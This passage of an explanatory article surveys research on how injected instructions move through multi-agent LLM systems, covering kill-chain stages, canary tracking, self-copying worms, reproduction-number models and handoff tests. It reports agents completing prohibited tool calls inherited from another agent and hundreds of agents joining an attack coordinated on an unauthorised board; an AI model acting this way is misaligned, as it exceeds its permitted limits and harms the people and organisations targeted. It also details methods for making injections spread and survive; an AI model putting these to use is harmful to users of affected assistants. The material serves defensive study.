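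An attack that succeeds less often can still cause more harm. If an indirect injection misleads only the agent that reads it, 100 attempts at a 43 percent success rate mislead 43 agents. If a cascading attack misleads all six agents, 100 attempts at 28 percent mislead 168. Paul and Nandy didn't measure damage this way, and the harm also depends on what each misled agent has permission to do.

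## How an injected instruction gets from reading to action

An attack success rate measures how often an agent takes the action the attacker wanted. When an attack fails, the rate doesn't show whether the agent never opened the poisoned page, left the instruction out of its notes, or reread it later and ignored it. Several recent studies therefore record what happens at each stage before the action.

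### Four stages

In a pipeline of two agents with a shared memory, an attack has four stages. The first agent reads the instruction, perhaps on a web page. It writes the instruction into memory or a summary. The second agent reads that text, and then it does what the instruction demands, such as emailing a file to the attacker. Each stage has a pass-through rate, the share of injected instructions reaching it that leave it still effective, and the chance of success is the product of the four:

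P(success) = P(read) × P(stored | read) × P(reread | stored) × P(acted on | reread)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(stored | read) is the share of the instructions the agent read that it also stored.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The first agent opens the page in 600 of them, and its summary keeps the instruction in 300. The second agent reads 240 of those summaries and acts on 60. The pass-through rates are 60, 50, 80 and 25 percent, and their product is 6 percent. Halving any one of them halves the success rate to 3 percent, but a defender who lowers either of the first two also keeps more instructions out of memory, where other agents may find them.

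The product is exact when the four rates come from the same runs, but it can be badly wrong when they come from separate tests. Suppose half of all injected instructions are blunt and half are polite. The first agent drops every blunt one and stores every polite one, and the second agent would follow 40 percent of blunt ones and 10 percent of polite ones. Tested separately on an even mix, the agents have pass-through rates of 50 and 25 percent, which predicts that 12.5 percent of instructions get through both. But only polite instructions reach the second agent, so just 5 percent of all instructions actually get through both.

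Some attacks skip the middle stages. An agent that can read web pages and send mail may act on an instruction immediately, in which case only reading and acting matter. Memory adds stages and delays the effect. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that stored text can't influence an agent until a later step loads it into the context. *MemHarmBench* (2026) treats an agent's first exposure to an instruction, its decision to keep it, and the later session in which the instruction affects a decision as separate stages.

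Within a single session, the injected text stays in every later context, as *AgentSys* (2026) notes, so it doesn't need to be reloaded. A model that ignored the instruction once has to ignore it again in each of those contexts.

### Tracking a marker through the pipeline

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured all four stages by adding a marker to each injected instruction. The marker was the word "SECRET" followed by eight random hexadecimal digits (about 4.3 billion possibilities), so it was very unlikely to appear by accident. Wang then looked for it in the text the first agent received, what that agent wrote to memory, what the second agent read from memory, and the contents of the tool call that sent the final report. Security engineers call such a marker a canary and the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain.

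The agents had to summarise a document and email the result. Wang made 428 attacked runs on text with no defence, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, a DeepSeek model, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. All five models received the injected instruction in every run, so the differences between them arose later.

GPT-4o-mini's summaries kept the marker every time, GPT-5-mini's kept it 15 percent of the time, and the two Claude models' never kept it. No attack succeeded in 164 runs with the Claude models, which suggests a true success rate below about 2 percent for attacks like these. With GPT-4o-mini, 53 percent of attacks succeeded (95 percent confidence interval 41 to 65). Because its summaries always kept the marker, the other attacks must have failed after the summary. When a Claude model wrote the summary that other agents would read, none of 40 markers entered the shared memory.

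DeepSeek's result depended on the channel. The attack failed in all 24 runs that delivered the instruction through memory and succeeded in all eight that delivered it through tool output. Even with so few runs, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 percent intervals for the attack's success rate, roughly 0 to 14 percent and 68 to 100 percent, do not overlap. A test that covered only memory would have rated DeepSeek as highly as Claude and far above GPT-4o-mini, against which the attack succeeded in all 12 memory runs.

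The injected instructions were undisguised, and all five models predate the current flagships. One of the four attack scenarios, which tried to get the agent extra permissions, succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs. Wang thinks this is probably because the attack texts were weak, not because the models resisted them. The experiments also can't show whether Claude's behaviour comes from its training, the system prompt or how the tools present text.

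The marker is an imperfect sign of an instruction. A summary could keep the instruction but drop the marker, so the method would miss it. A model could also refuse the instruction but quote the marker in its explanation, which would count as a successful attack. Wang reports checking "all 22 compromised text-surface runs" by hand and finding no such mistakes. But the attack success rate and confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini imply about 34 successful attacks on that model alone, so the check probably didn't cover every run behind the published figures.

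### Defences on the wrong channel

Wang also tested four defences. The first filtered what agents wrote to memory, and the second looked for malicious intent in the queries an agent sent to its tools. The third, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. The fourth combined the other three. According to the abstract, attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against each defence.

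Wang attributes the failures to defences that covered a different channel from the one the attack used. For example, the detector examined what the agent sent to its tools, but the instruction arrived in a tool's output. A memory filter can't help either if an agent acts on a tool's output directly.

However, Wang's account of the memory filter is inconsistent. In a later test that hid the instruction in PDF files, the filter stopped all six attacks on DeepSeek and all six on GPT-4o-mini. Wang says the filter worked on every channel tested, which contradicts the 100 percent in the abstract. In the conclusion, Wang claims only that each defence failed on at least one channel, which fits the reported results better. All the defences were also simple imitations of the methods they represent, so the results don't show how well a commercial product would perform.

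### When the two agents differ

In the PDF test, the first agent read the file and wrote to memory, and the second read the memory and sent the report. Wang paired different models to find out which agent matters more. Each row of the table covers three runs with an instruction at the end of the document.

| First agent | Second agent | Stored in memory | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
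| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Haiku | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude Haiku left the instruction out when it wrote the memory itself, but followed the instruction in two of three runs when GPT-4o-mini had written the memory. A model that resists instructions in documents may therefore still follow them in another agent's notes. With only three runs, the true rate could be from 21 to 94 percent, and Wang treats the finding as a hypothesis.

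GPT-4o-mini acted on the instruction every time it read DeepSeek's notes and never when it read its own. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the order word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something less like a command. If so, the last stage's pass-through rate depends on how an earlier agent worded the text, and multiplying rates from separate tests of the two agents would give the wrong answer, as it did with the blunt and polite instructions. The marker could then also remain in a summary that has already weakened the order.

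GPT-5-mini did not open the PDF in any of its 18 runs. Wang excluded it from the analysis because failing to read the file does not count as resisting the injection.

### Attacks the agent never reads

In most tasks an agent doesn't open every file or call every tool, so some injected instructions go unread. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much this matters for ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The experiment used 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, each designed around three tools in a fixed order. Rashidi placed an instruction in the output of one tool at a time and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address, file or other target appeared in a later tool call.

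GPT-4o-mini gave these results, with 20 runs at each position:

| Position of the poisoned tool | Runs that read the instruction | Of those, runs that followed it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The agent often finished before it reached the poisoned tool. For example, when a user asked about the week's meetings, it checked the calendar and answered, so it never read the instruction in the contacts tool. The agent read the instruction in 90 percent of runs at the first position, but in only 35 percent at the second. If it had been equally likely at both positions to follow the instruction after reading it, this drop alone would have reduced the success rate from 60 to 23 percent, close to the 20 percent that Rashidi measured.

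The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions mostly result from the design. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent reached those positions only when it made extra calls. A longer task might well expose the agent to an instruction at those positions.

Among runs that read the instruction, the share that followed it also fell, from 67 to 57 to 29 percent. Rashidi suggests that the context an agent builds up during a task makes an unrelated instruction easier to ignore. The evidence for this is weak. A difference as large as that between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time. One of the two successes at the third position also came from a run in which the agent called that tool first. And the tasks that reach a third tool differ from the others, so they may be harder to hijack for other reasons.

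*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to remove that last problem. It defines an exposure state as the agent's context at the first step that contains the injected text. The method rebuilds this context exactly and runs the agent from there many times. Every run starts with the same task and history, so the share of runs that follow the instruction measures only what happens after the agent reads it. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works for models available only through an API.

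Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool's output, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. But the experiment placed equal numbers of attacks at each position, and a real attacker can choose the position. In the four file tasks, the attack worked twice at the first position and three times at the second, because the agent first searches for a file and then has to open it to do anything useful.

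The wording of the instruction affected whether the agent followed it but barely changed the number of runs in which the agent read it. At the first position, a plain request succeeded in 5 of the 18 runs in which the agent read it, a supposed official notice in 12 of 18, and an instruction to adopt a new role in 15 of 19. Rashidi found no statistically significant difference between the official notice and any other wording.

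Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injected instruction at any position. At the first position, it made no tool calls in 9 of 20 runs, so those runs aren't evidence of resistance. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but didn't comply. Rashidi warns that the attack success rate on Haiku would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60 percent if a task forced it to use its tools. The 11 runs don't support that, though they are too few to rule out a true rate as high as a quarter.

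### The turn limit

Developers often limit how many turns an agent can take, and Rashidi tested whether the limit affects the risk. The abstract, text and full results give an attack success rate at the first position of 60 percent with a limit of three or five turns and 65 percent with a limit of seven. The paper's overview diagram contradicts these figures, giving 10 percent for a limit of three and presenting the lower limit as a way to block attacks.

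The diagram is probably wrong. A separate breakdown lists 12 of 20 attacks as successful under the three-turn limit, and Rashidi describes one that took only two steps. The rates at the second and third positions were also the same under every limit. We can't infer much about longer tasks from this result, because three turns were already enough for most of these tasks.

### The agent as a graph

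The four-stage model describes a single path, but many agents have components that feed into each other. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) represent the agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, leads from it to any component that uses its output. They call the method Agent Robustness Evaluation.

Each edge has a weight λ, which measures the adversarial influence passing along it. The weight is the attack success rate that would result if every downstream component followed the material on that edge and the attacker did not interfere further along. If a captioner, which describes images in words, produces captions that push the attacker's goal in 80 percent of runs, the edge leaving it has a weight of 0.8. If the policy model, which chooses the agent's actions, follows such a caption half the time, the edge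 leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the policy model's pass-through rate, 50 percent.

The weight of an edge depends only on what comes before it, so a developer who replaces the policy model needs to remeasure only the later edges.

Wu and colleagues applied this to web agents on 200 tasks in a simulated shop, a classifieds site and a forum. In the image attacks, the attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could imperceptibly change one picture, altering each value by at most 16/256 of the brightness range. That picture made up less than 5 percent of the pixels the agent saw. Each task began on the page with the picture, so the agent always saw it. The success rates therefore exclude the stage that accounted for most of the fall in Rashidi's experiment. Attacks would succeed less often on agents that have to find the page themselves.

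Developers add captioners to make agents more capable, but captions also made a GPT-4o agent easier to attack. When the agent used a captioner with openly available weights, 31 percent of attacks succeeded. The attacker could use those weights to calculate the perturbation, and 92 percent of the resulting captions contained the attacker's text. About a third of those captions led GPT-4o to do what the attacker wanted. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attacker had to design the perturbation on other models. The attacker's text then appeared in 38 percent of captions, and 19 percent of attacks succeeded. Without captions, 10 percent of attacks succeeded.

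### When an evaluator helps the attacker

An evaluator is a model that reviews the agent's finished attempt and either accepts it or writes criticism, which the agent uses to try once more. A value function scores several possible next actions so that the agent can pick the best. Wu and colleagues compared agents with and without each of these components.

| What the attacker can reach | Success with an evaluator | Success with a value function |
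|---|---|---|
| Policy model, with no added component | 31% | 31% |
| Policy model, but not the added component | 25% | 26% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |
| Only the added component | 8% | 8% |

A clean evaluator helped by rejecting some of the harmful attempts. The agent made a harmful first attempt in 31 percent of runs, and the evaluator accepted it in 18 percent of all runs. It accepted a harmful second attempt in another 7 percent, for a total of 25 percent.

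When the evaluator also read the attacker's material, it accepted harmful first attempts in 21 percent of runs. It also rejected more harmless attempts, and some of its criticism directed the agent toward the attacker's goal. Second attempts then added 15 percent instead of 7. Criticism from an attacked evaluator could also mislead a policy model that had seen nothing malicious.

The value function did harm in a similar way. The agent proposed up to three actions, including ones it would normally be unlikely to take. This gave the attacker more options, and the attacked value function could give the highest score to the one the attacker wanted.

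Whether an added reviewer reduces risk therefore depends on whether the attacker can reach it. Wu and colleagues created the clean cases by giving the reviewer a caption of the original image. This may be hard to do in practice, since a reviewer usually has to look at the same page as the agent. The changes of 5 to 7 percentage points are also fairly small, amounting to 10 to 14 tasks if each arrangement ran on all 200.

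The graph also helps to judge a defence before anyone attacks it. In one test, GPT-4o captioned each image separately and replaced any text on the page that disagreed with its caption. This reduced the success of attacks on the original captioner to almost zero. But the defence relies on GPT-4o's captions, and the earlier experiment showed that an attacker could corrupt 38 percent of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who adapts to the defence could succeed at most 38 percent of the time. The real rate would probably be lower, because the policy model doesn't follow every corrupted caption.

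### Effects that appear late in a chain

A pass-through rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the four-stage model implies that an attack can't get stronger along a chain. Self-copying instructions, which the next section covers, are an exception. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026; not the Wang of *Kill-Chain Canaries*) reports a pattern that seems to contradict this implication.

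Zhaohui Wang tested a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents, the Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator, each with its own system prompt and context. Wang injected material such as false facts, preferences and instructions into only the Planner, and a separate model judged whether each agent's output reflected it. Of the 300 runs, 100 had no checks between the agents.

| Agent | Contaminated outputs in 100 runs without checks |
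|---|---|
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

Contamination nearly doubled from the first agent to the last. It affected all four agents in 39 runs and at least one agent in 78. The Planner's output was contaminated in only 40 of those 78 runs, so in the other 38 its output looked clean and a later agent's didn't.

The injection must have passed through the Planner in those runs without a visible effect. For example, a preference for a particular programming language may make no difference to a plan but determine what the Specialist recommends. So the visible effect grew along the chain, but the number of injected instructions need not have grown. A developer who inspected only the Planner's output would have missed almost half of the contaminated runs.

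These figures also measure a milder outcome than the attacks earlier in this section, because an output counted as contaminated if it adopted the injected content, whether or not any harmful action followed. The 100 runs came from five scenarios with 20 variations each, and results within a scenario may be very similar. For example, the Planner's 40 percent rate could come from two scenarios that always contaminated it and three that never did.

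Zhaohui Wang repeated the experiment with checks at each handover. One check compared the agents' outputs with reference outputs from before the injection and reduced contamination of the final output from 75 percent to zero. Another, which detected unusual behaviour, reduced it to 4 percent. With either check, at least one agent still produced contaminated output in 60 of 100 runs, so the checks mainly stopped contamination from spreading. The zero result is a best case because a deployed system usually has no clean reference outputs.

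The effect of an injection can also appear late within a single conversation. Zhaohui Wang injected four types of content into three models and tested each of the 12 combinations five times, over 20 turns of unrelated conversation. In three combinations, the model showed no sign of the injected content in its first answer but had adopted it in all five runs by turn 20. Injected preferences, by contrast, affected all three models from the start and still did at turn 20.

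## How instructions and errors spread between agents

In a single line of agents, no stage can pass on more injected instructions than it receives, but in other pipelines several agents can read the same output. If an injected instruction also makes agents copy it into their outputs, one poisoned document can affect many agents, including some the attacker didn't know about.

### What a self-copying instruction needs

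Suppose an AI office assistant reads a supplier's report that contains an injected instruction, and saves the instruction in its long-term memory. A week later its user asks for a budget memo, and the assistant puts the instruction in the memo. A colleague's assistant reads the memo and saves the instruction too, even though the two assistants never exchanged a message.

An injected instruction can spread from one assistant to another only if it survives in the first assistant's output, that output reaches the second assistant, and the second assistant accepts it. To keep spreading, the copied text must also include the order to copy it. If the first assistant writes a memo that only repeats the attacker's goal, such as recommending one supplier, a colleague's assistant that reads the memo may adopt the recommendation but has no instruction to pass it on.

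Agents can have a channel between them that nobody intended. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) (a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested web agents) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, runs each test in its own container, a walled-off environment on the same computer. With the default settings, a program in one container could read a file that another container offered, because both were on the same network. The probe used no language model and already had the other container's address, so it doesn't show that an agent would find this path. In Harbor, which gives each test its own network, the same kind of read failed.

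An ordinary error can spread without an instruction to copy it, because agents reuse each other's text as part of their work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's system instructions and tracked which agents came to rely on it. They tested six frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents per team. In five frameworks every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth 89 percent did, even though some teams included a reviewer. System instructions have more authority than text on a web page, so a claim injected through a web page might not spread as far.

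### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number R, the average number of others that one infected person infects. For agents,

R = contacts × probability of passing on

A contact occurs each time another agent receives an infected agent's output while the infection lasts. The probability of passing on the infection is the chance that the copy survives in that output and the receiving agent accepts it. Suppose an infected agent's output reaches six clean agents. If the copy survives in half of the outputs and the receiving agents accept half of the surviving copies, the probability is 25 percent and R, the number of contacts times that probability, is 1.5.

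When R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last. One infected agent then leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) infected agents, including itself. For R = 0.8, the total is five. When R is above 1, the generations grow until few clean agents are left.

An outbreak with R above 1 can still die out by chance. If half of all infected agents infect three others and half infect nobody, R is 1.5, but half of outbreaks end with the first agent and about 62 percent eventually die out, even with an unlimited supply of agents to infect. A developer who plants one instruction and sees it disappear therefore hasn't shown that R is below 1.

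A single average can also mislead when agents differ. Suppose each infected research agent infects four writing agents, and each of those infects half a research agent on average. One infected research agent then leads to two infected research agents after two handoffs, so infections grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per handoff. Testing only the writing agents would give 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the infection would die out.

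Wu and colleagues handle such mixtures with a matrix whose entries give the number of agents of each type that one agent of a given type infects. R is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. R gives the long-run growth per step, whereas the spectral norm gives the largest possible growth in one step.

### From email assistants to shared files

The best-known early demonstrations date from 2024. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread through email assistants that retrieve old messages when they draft new ones. The assistant automatically indexed an incoming email, retrieved it while writing to somebody else, and copied its instructions into the new email, which took them to the next mailbox. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, spread through direct messages between language models in one system.

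Agent Smith placed a perturbed image, rather than text, in one simulated agent's memory, and the image spread to other agents as they talked in pairs. Text loses content when a model paraphrases it, but an agent can forward an image file unchanged.

Later work studied agents with files and long-term memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes two attacks on such agents from the same year. In AgentWorm, the instruction travels through group messages and changes an agent's configuration files, so it persists after the conversation ends. In Autonomous LLM Agent Worms, files carry the instruction, scheduled tasks bring it back into the context, and shared messaging services take it from one platform to another. One study of poisoned skill files also tested social media posts as a channel, but the instruction never spread beyond the first agent it infected.

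According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that adversarial training of its models had produced injected instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measures how far an instruction can spread between assistants linked only by the files their users exchange. Each simulated user has one assistant with a private memory. The assistants run in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants, and act only when their users ask them to read, write or edit a document.

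The main test used 36 groups of 3 to 12 assistants, with one poisoned document per group. A larger test used three groups of 30 assistants, with three poisoned documents per group and up to 60 time steps. Every assistant in a group ran on the same model. A separate model judged whether each assistant's memory contained the attacker's goal and the instruction to pass it on.

| Model | Small groups: kept the goal | Small groups: kept goal and copying instruction | Groups of 30: kept the goal | Groups of 30: early R |
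|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

The longest chain in the larger groups reached eight hops. The first hop is the reading of the original document, so eight hops involve seven transfers from one assistant to another. Among the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, the longest chain ranged from three to eight hops. (For Kimi-K2.6 the paper gives a maximum of seven hops in one place and eight in another.)

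The groups of 30 had higher percentages, but they also started with more poisoned documents and ran for longer, so the results don't show that larger groups are more vulnerable. The researchers also scheduled the file exchanges so that every assistant could be reached by two to six separate documents. In a real office, some assistants might never read anything their colleagues wrote.

The early R covers agents infected in the first 15 time steps, when most of the group was still uninfected. Each value is an average over only 19 to 30 agents. Kimi-K2.6 has a high value of 2.1 because one agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, the average is about 1.4.

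For agents infected between steps 16 and 30, R was only 0.4 to 0.9. R has to fall in a closed group. If 24 of 30 agents become infected and three of them caught the instruction from the original documents, the agents caused 21 infections, an average of 0.88 per infected agent. An R measured over a whole outbreak is therefore always below 1, however fast the instruction spread at first.

The two factors in R also differ between models. Infected assistants running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the goal in about 85 percent of the documents they wrote. The other two models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, did so about half as often. When a clean assistant read an infected document, it adopted the goal 69 percent of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a clean assistant adopts the goal after reading one document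 by an infected assistant, which is roughly 29 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna and 85 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By this rough calculation, R exceeds 1 once clean assistants read an infected assistant's documents about 3.4 times with GPT-5.6 Luna, or 1.2 times with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In the larger groups, the 20 percent of infected agents that spread the infection most caused 69 percent of the infections between agents, and 53 percent of infected agents infected nobody. In one run, one document directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Clearing its writer's memory would not have stopped this, because the document was still in circulation.

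These results come from attacks that the researchers tuned separately to each model. They needed 109 trial runs to find a text that spread reliably with GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 to find one for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped looking for one that worked with Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost.

The attack also relied on a service run by the attacker. An infected assistant wrote a short version of the instruction into each new document, then sent the document to this service, which restored the full text, so copying errors couldn't build up from one assistant to the next. The attack fails if the assistant can't send files to unknown services.

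### When a disturbance grows

Xie and colleagues model the whole group round by round. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a false claim by round t and still holds it. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a probability β of passing it to any given reader and a probability δ of dropping it. The communication graph records who reads whom, and its matrix A has a_ij = 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. Then

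s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − (1 − β a_i1 s_1(t)) × … × (1 − β a_in s_n(t))]

The first term is the chance that agent i already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but adopted it from at least one of the agents it reads. The product inside the brackets is the chance that none of those agents passed it on, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

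Early on, every s is small. The factor 1 − s_i is then close to 1, and products of two small probabilities are negligible, so the bracket is roughly β times the sum of s_j over the agents that i reads. Writing s for the list of all the probabilities gives

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

The long-run growth factor of this rule is 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of A. The claim spreads early on if this factor is above 1, which means

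βρ > δ

This is the same condition as R > 1. An infected agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and infects about βρ others per round, so R is about βρ/δ.

In this example, six agents have two-way links and δ = 0.5, so an agent holding the claim drops it with probability 0.5 in each round. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other five, and ρ is 5. In a star, the hub can pass the claim to five workers, and each can pass it back, so a fivefold increase takes two rounds and ρ is √5. In a chain, the two end agents have one neighbour each and the others have two, and ρ is 2 cos(π/7).

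| Layout | Two-way links | Spectral radius ρ | Threshold for β | Growth per round at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 15 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Star | 5 | 2.24 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Chain | 5 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

At β = 0.2, the claim spreads in the mesh but dies out in the star and the chain. The star and the chain both have five links, but the star has a lower threshold because all its links meet at the hub.

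The long-run growth factor does not reflect where the claim starts. After one round, the expected number of agents holding the claim is 0.5 + 5 × 0.2, or 1.5, if it starts at the hub of the star, and 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7, if it starts at a worker. Xie and colleagues found a larger difference in LangGraph and CrewAI teams with a star layout. A false claim planted at the hub infected every agent, while one planted at a worker gave infection rates of 10 percent in LangGraph and 16 percent in CrewAI. If these teams had four agents, as in the earlier test, a single infected agent would make the rate 25 percent, so the worker must often have failed to adopt the claim itself.

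Nothing in a one-way pipeline can return to an earlier agent, so a disturbance eventually leaves the pipeline, and the spectral radius ρ is zero. The condition βρ > δ therefore can't hold for any β, yet the claim can still reach the last agent. With β = 0.9 and one attempt at each of five handoffs, it does so 59 percent of the time. In a one-way chain of five agents that Xie and colleagues tested, 92 percent of agents were infected at the end. The condition misses this risk because it detects growth through loops, while the risk in a one-way pipeline depends on the pass-through rates of its stages.

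### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues first fitted the model to the spread of a random codeword among five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. The model's predictions of the average share of infected agents were typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points, and by about 17 points for runs with real attacks.

The codeword test is easy to pass because each fit adjusted two numbers, β and δ, to match only four points on a curve. Each fit also started every agent at the same average level of infection, so the test didn't check whether the model predicts which agent infects which.

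The fitted β also varied with the layout, from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the one-way chain. In the model, β describes how readily agents adopt a claim and the graph accounts for the layout, so the same test should give a similar β in every layout. A developer therefore can't safely measure β in a chain and use it to predict spread in a mesh.

β also depends on how the message is worded, so layout and model aren't enough to predict it. In most settings, a bare false claim reached the final output in fewer than 12 percent of runs. When the message presented the same claim as company policy, the claim reached the final output in at least 85 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. The exception was CrewAI, at 32 to 52 percent. LangGraph, which has the same star layout, reached 100 percent.

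The fitted recovery rates were very low, with δ between 0 and 0.025 in the codeword test and between 0 and 0.02 in the attack runs. At δ = 0.02, an agent would keep a false claim for 50 rounds on average, and the thresholds for β in the six-agent example would fall to about 0.004 for the mesh, 0.009 for the star and 0.011 for the chain. Every fitted β for an undefended team was at least 0.22, so the condition predicts growth in any such team with loops and can't be used to tell safer layouts from riskier ones.

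These recovery rates are probably too low. If every agent in a codeword trial became infected, the researchers counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, so none could count as recovered. Five rounds are also too few to measure a rate of a few percent. In a separate set of fits, the recovery rate δ was 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen, compared with 0.000 and 0.002 in the attack runs.

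Even a successful defence can leave a system above the fitted threshold. A strict message filter reduced the final share of infected agents in the LangGraph team from 80 to 4 percent, but the fitted δ was zero, so any positive β put the system above the threshold. In the model, the filter reduced growth from 65 to 7 percent per round, which was enough to keep infections low over a short run. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ/δ as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

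### What limits the spread

Text degrades when models rewrite it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this by removing the attacker's service, so that assistants had to reproduce the whole instruction themselves. One poisoned document infected 21 percent of assistants on average. It infected at least one assistant in 38 percent of runs, and the infection reached a second hop in 30 percent and a third in 12 percent. The lower rates aren't due only to the missing service, because this test also used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the search for a better attack text found none.

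Infected assistants omitted the instruction more often than they paraphrased it. Those at the first hop left it out of 32 percent of the documents they wrote, and those at the next two hops left it out of about 65 percent. Of the copies that survived, 72 to 80 percent contained the copying instruction word for word. If an assistant includes the instruction in 35 percent of its documents, clean assistants have to read about three of them, and accept every copy they find, for R to reach 1.

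Recovery did little to stop the spread. Once an assistant had saved the goal and the copying instruction, both almost always stayed in its memory for the 15 time steps the researchers checked. This result, which doesn't depend on a fitted model, agrees with the low recovery rates in *From Spark to Fire*. OpenClaw doesn't screen what its assistants save, and nothing in particular prompts an assistant to delete a note that looks like its user's preference.

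Refusal limits spread more when the goal is openly harmful. The main experiments mostly used harmless goals or false beliefs, such as a preference for a soft drink. With goals such as weakening a security control, the share of infected assistants fell from 38 to 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 47 to 32 percent for Kimi-K2.6. It barely changed for GPT-OSS-120B, at 83 percent.

An agent may also refuse a user's request but carry it out when continuing another agent's unfinished work. Wu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 office and technical scenarios. The recipient agent inherited a history in which another agent had inspected the task and prepared a prohibited tool call. Its only new instruction was to continue. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the recipient carried out the prohibited action.

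| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (modified) | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The 95 percent figure comes from the same modified model that wrote the unsafe histories. Wu and colleagues chose that model because it refuses less often. Results from the other three models are better evidence, and each of those models was at least 30 percentage points more likely to act on inherited work than on a direct request. Each figure comes from one run of each scenario.

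At a 40 percent acceptance rate, R would be above 1 if each agent handed its work to at least three others and every recipient that acted also passed the work on. RogueHandoff tests only one handoff, though, so it doesn't show whether recipients would pass anything on.

The form of the inherited work also matters. Wu and colleagues cut the histories short at several points and gave them to two of the models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never carried out the prohibited action when given a partial history. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 6 of the 22 cases where the cut fell just after a complete tool call, and in none of the other 38. Passing on a summary that describes a plan but leaves out the prepared call may therefore be less dangerous, although the researchers didn't test summaries.

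DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't complete the task safely in any of the 60 partial cases. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. Inaction in these tests isn't the same as recovery, so Wu and colleagues don't estimate a recovery rate from their data.

An unsafe plan can also spread without an outside attacker. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues, who cite these figures, caution that the agents could also have converged on the board because they shared task inputs or discovered it independently.

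An outbreak is harder to stop when it spreads between companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some failures between agents are beyond any one organisation's control. A company can clear its own assistants' memories and delete infected files, but a supplier's assistant can send the injected instruction back in the next document.

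## How an agent's resistance to injection is measured

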